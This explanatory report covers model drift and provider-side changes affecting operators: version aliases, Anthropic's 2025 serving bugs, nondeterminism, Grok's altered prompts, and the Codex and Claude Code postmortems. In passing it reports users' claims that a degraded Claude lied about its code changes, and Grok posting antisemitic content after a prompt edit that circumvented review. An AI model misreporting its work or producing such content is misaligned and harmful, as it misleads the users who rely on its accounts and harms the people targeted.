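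### How an average score hides change

On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a drop that an operator might have ignored, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of these may have changed from one wrong answer to another, so the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right together make up at most 12.2% of the total. Because accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, the share that went from right to wrong must be 4.2 points larger than the share that went from wrong to right. Therefore, at most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% went from wrong to right.

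GPT-3.5 is the more extreme case, since its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points while 27.9% of its answers changed. By the same arithmetic, up to 14% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong, with almost as many going from wrong to right. A hospital that tracked only the model's accuracy would have seen almost no change.

*LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look up financial information, compares three agents' results on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September 2026. The agent built on DeepSeek had the same number of right answers on both days, but 11 of its answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. The agent built on Kimi had three fewer right answers on the second day, with 19 such changes, and the agent built on GLM had two fewer, with 22. Because the correct answer to 56 of the 85 questions also changed between the two days, these results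 are not evidence that a provider changed anything.

Mismatch counts chance variation between runs as well as changes between versions. To measure the chance variation, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. The two runs gave different answers on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so chance can explain only a small part of that difference.

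Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these two figures the closest published counterpart to a null test, which compares a model with itself and should come out at zero. Chen and colleagues give no such baseline for the medical exam, so some of the 12.2% may be chance. Their numbers for the visual puzzles are less reliable because they contradict each other. The text says that more than 90% of the replies stayed the same, but a caption says that more than 60% changed.

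### Which operators met the change, and when

The study compared snapshots that OpenAI kept fixed, so the changes reached an application only when its requests moved from one snapshot to another. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released the June snapshots and announced that the plain names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to them on 27 June (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). OpenAI called these "the stable model names", although they were aliases. Operators who used them had two weeks' notice before the model behind their applications changed.

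Operators who called the March snapshots by name saw no change that day. OpenAI had planned to retire those snapshots on 13 September 2023, but on 20 July, after hearing from customers, it postponed the retirement until at least June 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 for the March version of GPT-3.5 and 26 March 2026, almost three years after the alias had moved, for the March version of GPT-4.

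An operator who kept an application pinned to the March version of GPT-4 until OpenAI retired it never had to use the June version. By then OpenAI was recommending GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as the replacement, so the operator eventually faced a different and probably larger change. Operators who pinned the March version of GPT-3.5 could also skip the June version, because OpenAI retired both on the same day. The June version of GPT-4 has lasted the longest of these four, and OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026.

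The number of applications that changed on 27 June 2023 is unknown because OpenAI did not publish what share of its customers used aliases rather than snapshots. The study also does not show when people using the ChatGPT website began to get the June behaviour.

This was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's test, because OpenAI gave both a version name and a date. But the announcement would not have helped an operator prepare for the changes Chen and colleagues measured. In it, OpenAI promoted function calling, which lets the model send structured requests for action to the operator's software, and a GPT-3.5 that followed the system prompt more reliably. OpenAI did not mention shorter written reasoning, formatting marks around code or refusals to give an opinion. In its 20 July note, OpenAI conceded that there might be "some tasks where the performance gets worse" and advised operators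 worried about this to pin a version.

### Later studies

Two snapshots cannot show whether a service changes gradually or in jumps. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that began asking ChatGPT 1,000 questions a day in March 2023, with a much larger set once a month. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, under 5%, on common benchmarks. Both results can be right, because standard benchmarks mainly test whether an answer is correct, while the largest changes in the two-snapshot study came from whether the model showed its working, agreed to answer, or kept to a format.

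Newer versions of a model still do worse on some tests. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 upgrades from one generation of an openly released model to the next, using benchmarks meant to measure trustworthiness. The average score moved by 8 points per upgrade, up or down, and 47.5% of the upgrades were for the worse. Operators who run such models themselves choose when to upgrade, so this is evidence of uneven progress, not of changes that a provider imposes.

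Other researchers have found changes under a single model name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put the same moral questions to a hosted model in June and again in August. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved, another was unchanged, and the model had started to refuse two questions on veterinary subjects. A single overall score could have hidden these differences. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reported a reversal in GPT-5's behaviour between August and October 2025. According to Kaplan, the researchers had accessed GPT-5 through a name that OpenAI could point to updated versions.

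Longer series suggest that models change both gradually and abruptly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) describes work by Cen and colleagues, who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found both kinds of change, and could match only some of the abrupt ones to known updates.

Vasilyev's own study comes closest to repeating the 2023 exercise on current models. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic scored the same 40 presidential actions twice a day, on a scale from −5 to +5. They also rated 15 imaginary reforms. The difference between two runs on the same day is a measure of chance variation, as it was for the repeat runs in 2023. It was 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini models and 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive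 days differed slightly more, probably because the order of the items changed each day. After that, the gap grew by at most 0.14 points over the next 24 days for every chatbot except Mistral.

Most of the change Vasilyev found came in steps. On 27 September the account used for the tests moved to Mistral's new interface, and from that day Mistral's comments on the presidential actions were three times as long and its stated confidence in its scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days it gave August, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less beneficial. Vasilyev infers that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. This seems likely, though a model's statements about itself are weak evidence on their own.

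The third step is the most puzzling. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became more neutral. It normally scored at most 2.5% of the actions as zero, but on those days it scored 8% as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The change ended on the day of the release. Vasilyev picked the five days after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but a comparison of all the days before the release with all the days after it still found a difference on 11 of 12 measures. All the tests used consumer chat windows, so it isn't known whether API operators got the same answers. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

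## How can outputs change when the model's weights do not?

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) attributed the problem to infrastructure bugs alone and described no change to the weights.

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Operators can call the models through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic aims to give users the same quality on all of them. Because of the three faults, it fell short of that aim for different models, on different services and at different times.

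| Fault | Models | Services | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API; far less on Bedrock and Vertex AI | 5 August | New routing from 4 September, complete on 16 September (Bedrock: 18 September) |
| Corrupted token probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | TPU servers of Anthropic's API | 25 August | Over by 28 August for Opus; rolled back on 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
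| Compiler fault in token selection | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | TPU servers of Anthropic's API | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3; later also for Sonnet 4 |

The first fault appeared while Anthropic was preparing to expand Sonnet 4's context window, the most text it can take in at once, to a million tokens. Anthropic had configured separate servers for the larger window, and its router mistakenly sent some ordinary short requests to them. Anthropic says the answers were worse, but does not say by how much or why servers set up for long inputs would handle short ones badly.

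The second fault came from an optimisation meant to make the TPU servers faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that Anthropic had already reported serving bugs that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. That fits the dates the company later gave for the corrupted output on those models, 25 to 28 August.

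Anthropic dates the third deployment to 25 August in its summary of the fault and to 26 August in its technical explanation. The later date is probably right, because *Model output quality* (2025), a log of notices on Anthropic's status page, also lists 26 August as the start of the fault.

### How the likeliest word could disappear

The third fault was in the code that picks each token from the model's list of probabilities. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has asked for a refund, and the weights give these invented probabilities for the first word of the reply:

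| Yes | Sorry | Sure | Please | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.120 | 0.055 | 0.005 |

If the code drew from the whole list, one reply in 200 would begin with "Banana". Top-p selection prevents this. The code starts with the most likely token and adds up the probabilities until the total reaches a threshold, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999. Here the running total is 0.412, then 0.820, 0.940 and 0.995. With a threshold of 0.99, the code discards "Banana" and draws from the first four tokens. Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of tokens instead, so a k of two would leave only "Yes" and "Sorry".

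Both methods depend on finding the tokens with the highest probabilities. A real list covers a model's entire vocabulary, and Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips, so sorting the list means moving data between chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the highest values quickly but may make mistakes among the lowest. When selecting the top four words in the example, it might return "Banana" instead of "Please", which would seldom matter.

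A separate problem came from mixing levels of numerical precision. Claude computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. The TPU's processor works natively in a 32-bit format, fp32, which keeps about seven. To gain speed, the compiler (the program that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip) could convert some steps to fp32 and leave others in bf16. In the example, an fp32 step puts "Yes" ahead by 0.412 to 0.408, but a step that keeps only two digits rounds both to 0.41 and may pick "Sorry". When steps that should have ranked the same token first gave different results, the most likely token sometimes dropped out altogether.

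Anthropic first noticed the missing tokens in December 2024, in requests at temperature zero, where the code should always pick the most likely token. It added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the mixed precision and rewrote the selection code. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

But the workaround had been hiding a second bug. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results, and could leave out the most likely token. If it returned the other four words in the example without "Yes", the chance that the reply would begin with "Sorry" would rise from 41% to 69%, so the customer would probably get an apology even though the weights still favoured the refund.

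This bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, whose performance penalty had become much smaller, and moved some more steps to fp32. The repair also changed outputs slightly, because tokens close to the top-p threshold might now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic advised that, in rare cases, users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

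### How many people the misrouting reached

Anthropic published figures on reach only for the routing fault. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests across its machines, sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Over the whole period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. This share is much larger than 0.8% because each person sends many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance that 45 requests all arrive correctly is 0.992^45, or about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted. A coding assistant can easily make 45 requests in a day's work, since it may send a new one each time it reads a file or runs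 a test. At the peak rate of 16%, a user who sent just two requests had a 29% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The requests were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once the router had sent a request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the follow-up requests there too. Imagine 1,000 users who send 45 requests each, with 360 of the 45,000 requests misrouted. If the errors fall at random, about 300 users get at least one bad answer, and most of those get exactly one. If the routing is perfectly sticky, the same 360 errors could all fall on eight users, who get only bad answers. Anthropic's real figures lie between these extremes. Many users got bad answers, and some got far more than the average suggests, while others with the same subscription might have noticed nothing.

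The faults largely spared customers of the cloud services. On Bedrock, the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000. Neither service had the other two faults. Two operators running the same prompts on the same model that August could therefore have had quite different results, depending on where they bought access. Anthropic did not say how many operators' applications the faults affected.

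### Why the faults took weeks to find

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) quotes one user who found Claude "significantly dumber" and said it had ignored its own plan. Others said it lied about the changes it had made to their code. Some people instead blamed the users for letting their conversations or codebases grow too large.

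Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to small groups first. None of this caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The benchmarks were also too noisy. If a quarter of the misrouted answers turned from right to wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower a benchmark score by 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 new questions that a model usually gets 80% right, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would have noticed the drop. In the worst hour, the score would have dropped by four points under the same assumption, but only a test running on the live servers at that time could have recorded it. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

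Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the engineers. The rules limit when staff may read conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so the engineers often could not see exchanges that would have helped them reproduce a bug. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates, so the reports did not point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, no one at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

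Outside engineers were sympathetic but had reservations. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wonders whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms is worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check that a small piece of code gives a known correct result. He thought that Anthropic was relying even more heavily on evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is fair for the third fault, since a test that compared the approximate top-k with an exact one might have exposed it directly. But that bug depended on batch size and neighbouring operations, so a simple test could also have missed it. Unit tests of the token selection would not have caught the routing fault.

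Anthropic reported two faults in a status notice on 9 September and said both were resolved. Eight days later, its postmortem described three. The corrected routing did not reach all of Anthropic's own servers until 16 September. An operator who read the notice and then saw another poor answer from Sonnet 4 would have had good reason to look for the problem in their own code.

### Did Anthropic lower quality when demand was high?

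Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by throttling Claude or serving a cheaper, compressed version. The company denied this in the postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

Nobody outside Anthropic can check this against its server logs, but it is believable because the company identified a particular compiler setting and published code that reproduces the bug. Some English answers also contained Thai greetings, which a provider secretly cutting costs would be unlikely to add. The 29 August change to load handling did make the misrouting much worse, but by accident.

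Anthropic had made a broader claim on its status page, that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". That claim does not fit its launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 with the hidden safeguards that could weaken answers about work on frontier AI models. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus later conceded that the company had lowered the quality of answers about AI research during the model's first two days, which he called a mistake. The narrower denial, about demand and load, may still be true.

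### Rounding errors and busy servers

Server load can unintentionally change a model's output by changing the order in which numbers are added. The order matters because computers round the results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. If it then adds another 4, it stores 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. A model performs a vast number of additions like these for each token, in number formats that keep few digits.

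Providers process requests in batches because chips work more efficiently that way, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip's software splits up its additions differently for inputs of different sizes, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers in a larger batch. This usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, like "Yes" and "Sorry" in the kettle reply, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different word.

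In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked an open model from the Qwen family to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the best of them.

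Engineers had often blamed this variation on chips that run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. But He found that repeating one multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result every time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers, but no single user can control or see which other requests are processed in the same batch as theirs.

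"New York City" is a different answer from "Queens" but hardly a worse one, so the experiment by He gives no support to the suspicion that models become stupider at busy times. The variation does matter for testing, however. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many regression suites, the tests that developers rerun to check that nothing has broken, assume that a temperature of zero makes a model repeatable. An operator's test that passed one day can fail the next only because the service was busier.

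Small differences can also add up over a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes runs of the same models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% in bf16, but hardly at all in fp32. That is fewer than three of the competition's 30 questions, but a reader who saw two of the bf16 scores might well conclude that someone had changed the model.

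The number format can change a model's output even on the same machine. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware, model and prompt fixed and got different outputs from bf16 and from fp16, another 16-bit format. On one type of chip, recomputing the model's last step in fp32 whenever the leading tokens had close scores raised the share of exact matches by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the response time. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, because most of the error then came from earlier steps.

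Quantization goes further, because it reduces the precision of the weights. A weight of 0.7372 might become 0.75 in a 4-bit format, which can represent only 16 values. The provider has not trained the model any further, but almost every weight has changed slightly, so the model's answers may change on any subject. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues warn in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that some providers might quietly serve quantized versions to save money. Claude's users suspected this kind of compression in 2025, but the faults Anthropic found were of other kinds.

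Ordinary fluctuation in a model's outputs looks different from a lasting change. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the probabilities of possible next tokens. The probabilities varied between requests but stayed around a steady average. If OpenAI had quantized the model partway through, the average would probably have shifted.

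### Grok's instructions on X

A provider can change a model's behaviour most easily by editing its instructions, known as the system prompt. The clearest examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran with an altered system prompt for users of X. xAI blamed two on employees who had acted without permission and the third on a faulty update.

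The first incident was in February. The second began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed Grok's prompt so that it would give what xAI, quoted by Gizmodo, called "a specific response on a political topic". Grok then brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted someone had circumvented it. According to SpaceDaily, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

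The third incident came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the X bot, and the update brought back old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Despite the monitoring xAI had promised in May, the update was live for 16 hours, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

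To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour went away. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines it singled out. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human". Following the second would make Grok sound like an extremist when it answered an extremist's post, although both instructions sound harmless.

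There were two earlier explanations. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the line on 8 July. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with its users. xAI's ablations are better evidence than either of these accounts, although the company did not publish enough for anyone to repeat the ablations. If xAI's account is right, publishing the prompt would not have warned anyone, because the harmful lines came in through other code.

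All three incidents involved Grok on X, and xAI did not mention in its statements any effect on operators who called its models with their own prompts. Wccftech quotes xAI as saying that the cause of the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

### Two coding assistants and their postmortems

After programmers complained that their AI assistants had got worse, OpenAI and Anthropic both published investigations. OpenAI investigated Codex, its programming assistant, which users had criticised since a new model launched in September 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) writes that the Codex team found several small causes but no single large one.

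Some of OpenAI's older hardware did slightly worse in evaluations, and the company took it out of service. A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format, had made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. One answer about a script that fills a program with demonstration data began in English and ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom resembles Claude's Thai greetings, and in both cases the fault was in the code around the weights.

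Part of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary, a step called compaction. More sessions were reaching this point, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. The team also found that its software had begun to add two stray line breaks to each request, and judged them harmless.

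During the search, OpenAI's engineers removed more than 60 feature flags (switches for optional pieces of code), reviewed over 100 code changes and traced individual complaints to the hardware that had produced the answer. They still seem to have missed a fault in the Codex program that runs on users' own computers. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), an outside developer's account, attributes the fault to a security measure that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025. The developer reported it with benchmarks on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

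Anthropic's 2026 report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the system prompt change of 16 April and two earlier changes. In the first, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort on most tasks, and much faster. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default and many complained. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

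As in 2025, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. In a strict sense this was true, because anyone could still select the same model at the same effort level. But users who left the setting alone got weaker answers because of the effort level Anthropic had chosen for them. They suspected that Anthropic was trying to save money, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* sets the affair in the context of an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Anthropic's only stated reasons were the delays and users' usage limits.

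The second change went wrong because of a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer back to why it made a particular edit. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them quicker to resume. The program should have done this once per session, but the bug made it do so again at every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less of its earlier reasoning as it worked. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also seems to have used up their allowances faster, because the service could no longer reuse text it had already processed.

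The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and related code to two of its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

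The instruction of 16 April limited Claude's final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and its remarks between steps to 25 words. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests while removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also asks more employees to use the public version of Claude Code, since many had been using a test version that customers never saw.

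Complaints had begun in early March, and by 14 April the business press was covering them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. The API was unaffected, but the three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code. A support assistant that an operator had built with the toolkit could therefore have had the same faults that Anthropic's own customers saw.

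## Why do operators' own settings not protect against a provider's change?

Operators who use the same model can build very different things on it. The kettle shop's assistant follows a short list of refund rules, while a law firm might give the model a long style guide, a search tool and samples of good memos. These differences give operators as a group some protection against a change that ruins many applications at once, but it is weak because most of these settings work through a model and software that the operators share.

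A formula separates the shared parts from the rest. When a deployment answers a user, its reply is a random draw from

P(y | x; w, s, p_i)

Here P is a probability, y is a possible reply and x is the user's message. The bar means "given". The weights are w, and s is everything else on the provider's side, including the serving code, the filters and any system prompt the provider adds. Operator i's settings, p_i, are its system prompt, examples, tools and temperature, along with whatever its application remembers about the user. The shop's settings are p_1 and the law firm's are p_2, but w and s have no number because both operators use the same weights and serving code.

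Operators therefore choose different inputs to the same function. When a provider changes w to w′ or s to s′, it replaces that function, and every operator's existing settings become inputs to the new one.

The formula slightly overstates how much deployments share. Operators who pin a snapshot keep their old w, and those who fine-tune a hosted model have their own version of w. Even s can differ between requests, as it did when Anthropic's router sent some of them to the wrong servers. But among deployments on the same version and servers, three things limit what different settings can do.

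An instruction works only if the model interprets it as the operator intended, and a new model may not. For example, telling GPT-4 to think step by step had stopped helping it with prime numbers by June 2023. Chen and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when it answered sensitive questions. It complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Some faults occur regardless of the instructions. When Anthropic's serving code corrupted the token probabilities, no system prompt could have reliably kept a Thai greeting out of an English reply.

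Operators also tune their settings to the old model, so their prompts correct that model's habits and leave out instructions for what it already did well. Suppose the kettle shop found its assistant curt and added "be warm and encouraging". If new weights make the model prone to flattery, that line makes the problem worse. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, compared four prompts for spotting toxic comments. On one set of comments, a detailed prompt performed best with four successive OpenAI models, but with the fifth it scored 8.7 points lower than a prompt that gave two examples.

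The last problem is that operators cannot delay a silent update, as users of a software library can. They all get it on the provider's schedule. Chishti and colleagues propose "compatibility gates", which block an update until it passes the operator's own tests. These gates work if the operator decides when to switch, but after a silent update, the new model is already answering customers by the time the tests run.

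### A thousand deployments

To illustrate how much the sharing matters, suppose 1,000 deployments run on one model and an average of ten fail each month. The table gives three hypothetical ways that average could come about.

| How failures happen | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployment has its own 1% chance of failing | 10 | about 3 | practically zero |
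| A shared event has a 1% chance and makes every deployment fail | 10 | about 99 | 1% |
| A shared event has a 2% chance, and each deployment then fails with probability one half | 10 | about 70 | 2% |

The standard deviation measures how far a month's total typically falls from the average. For independent failures it is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most months have between 4 and 16 failures. If the deployments only fail together, because of a single event, the total is either 0 or 1,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

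The last row allows for operators' different settings by assuming that half of the deployments happen to have settings that protect them from the bad update. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) now has two parts. Chance in which deployments fail once the bad update has happened contributes 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5. Chance in whether the update happens at all contributes 500² × 0.02 × 0.98, or 4,900. The total is 4,905, whose square root is about 70. Nearly all of the variation still comes from the shared update.

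The event is twice as likely in the last row only so that the average stays at 10. If its chance stays at 1%, the varied settings halve the expected number of failures to 5 and the standard deviation to about 50. That helps, but independent failures with the same average would have a standard deviation of only about 2.

Adding more operators doesn't help either. With 100,000 deployments, independent failures would average 1,000 a month with a standard deviation of about 31, or 3% of the average. In the scenario with the 2% event, the standard deviation would be about 7,000, still seven times the average.

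Operators' settings are also less independent than the example assumes, because many operators copy their prompts from one another or keep the ones that come with a popular framework. For example, every operator who used LangChain's ready-made agent unchanged depended on the same required format. When operators share a prompt as well as a model, their deployments are more likely to fail together.

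Reliability engineers call the failure of several units through one shared cause a common-cause failure. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together one time in 10,000. If the generators share a fuel tank and one failure in ten is due to bad fuel, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 900. Giving the generators different control panels would not prevent the failures caused by bad fuel, and a third generator on the same tank would fail along with the other two whenever the fuel was bad. Operators' prompts are like the control panels, except that a prompt can sometimes compensate for a fault in the shared model, and experiments are needed to find out how often.

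### What happens to fixed prompts when the model changes?

An update can help one prompt and hurt another, so diversity among operators might offer some protection. The best available test is a study by Ma and colleagues, who kept four prompts fixed across five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. One prompt contained only an instruction to label a comment toxic or non-toxic, the second put that instruction after the comment, the third explained what counts as toxic, and the fourth included two examples. They tested the prompts on 1,000 comments from a general collection and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They treated each pair of models as a possible update, which gave ten updates and 20 comparisons across the two datasets.

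Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, usually by more than five points. In 11 of the 20 comparisons, some prompts improved while others got worse. This is good evidence that operators with different prompts can fare differently.

In the other nine comparisons, all four prompts moved in the same direction. If each prompt had been equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others, all four would have moved the same way only about one time in eight, or two or three times in 20. This calculation is rough because the comparisons come from only five models and therefore overlap, but it suggests that updates tend to push different prompts in the same direction.

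The move from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is the clearest example. With all four prompts, accuracy fell on the GitHub discussions, by almost 17 points on average, and rose on the general comments, by almost 12. The effect of this update depended more on what the application did than on how the operator had worded the prompt.

Only one of the ten updates, the move from the March to the June version of GPT-3.5 in 2023, matches a switch that OpenAI made behind an alias. Ma and colleagues call it silent, although OpenAI had announced the date. On the general comments, the bare instruction lost 9.6 points and the prompt with examples gained 4.1. On GitHub, the bare instruction gained 1.2 points and the prompt with examples lost 4.0. The update affected the two prompts differently, but an operator could not have concluded from these results that examples make a prompt safer.

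Accuracy on the general comments mostly reflects how often a model flags non-toxic comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, better than any model with any prompt.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, examined what a prompt can protect. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three applications, which explained code, gave travel advice or wrote product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its application's requirements and left out the other ten. They ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

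Stating a requirement in the prompt protects it to some extent when the model changes. Requirements left out of the prompt were almost twice as likely to have a large regression, meaning that the model met them over 20% less often after an update. This happened to 5.9% of the unstated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

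But an operator can't simply list every requirement in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues added more requirements to a prompt, accuracy on them fell by as much as 19%, because the models could not reliably follow so many at once. Operators also rarely think to ask for what a model already does. Before April 2025, for example, few shops would have thought to write "do not praise customers for their complaints". In 41.1% of cases, the models Yang and colleagues tested met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so an operator testing the prompt would have seen no reason to mention it.

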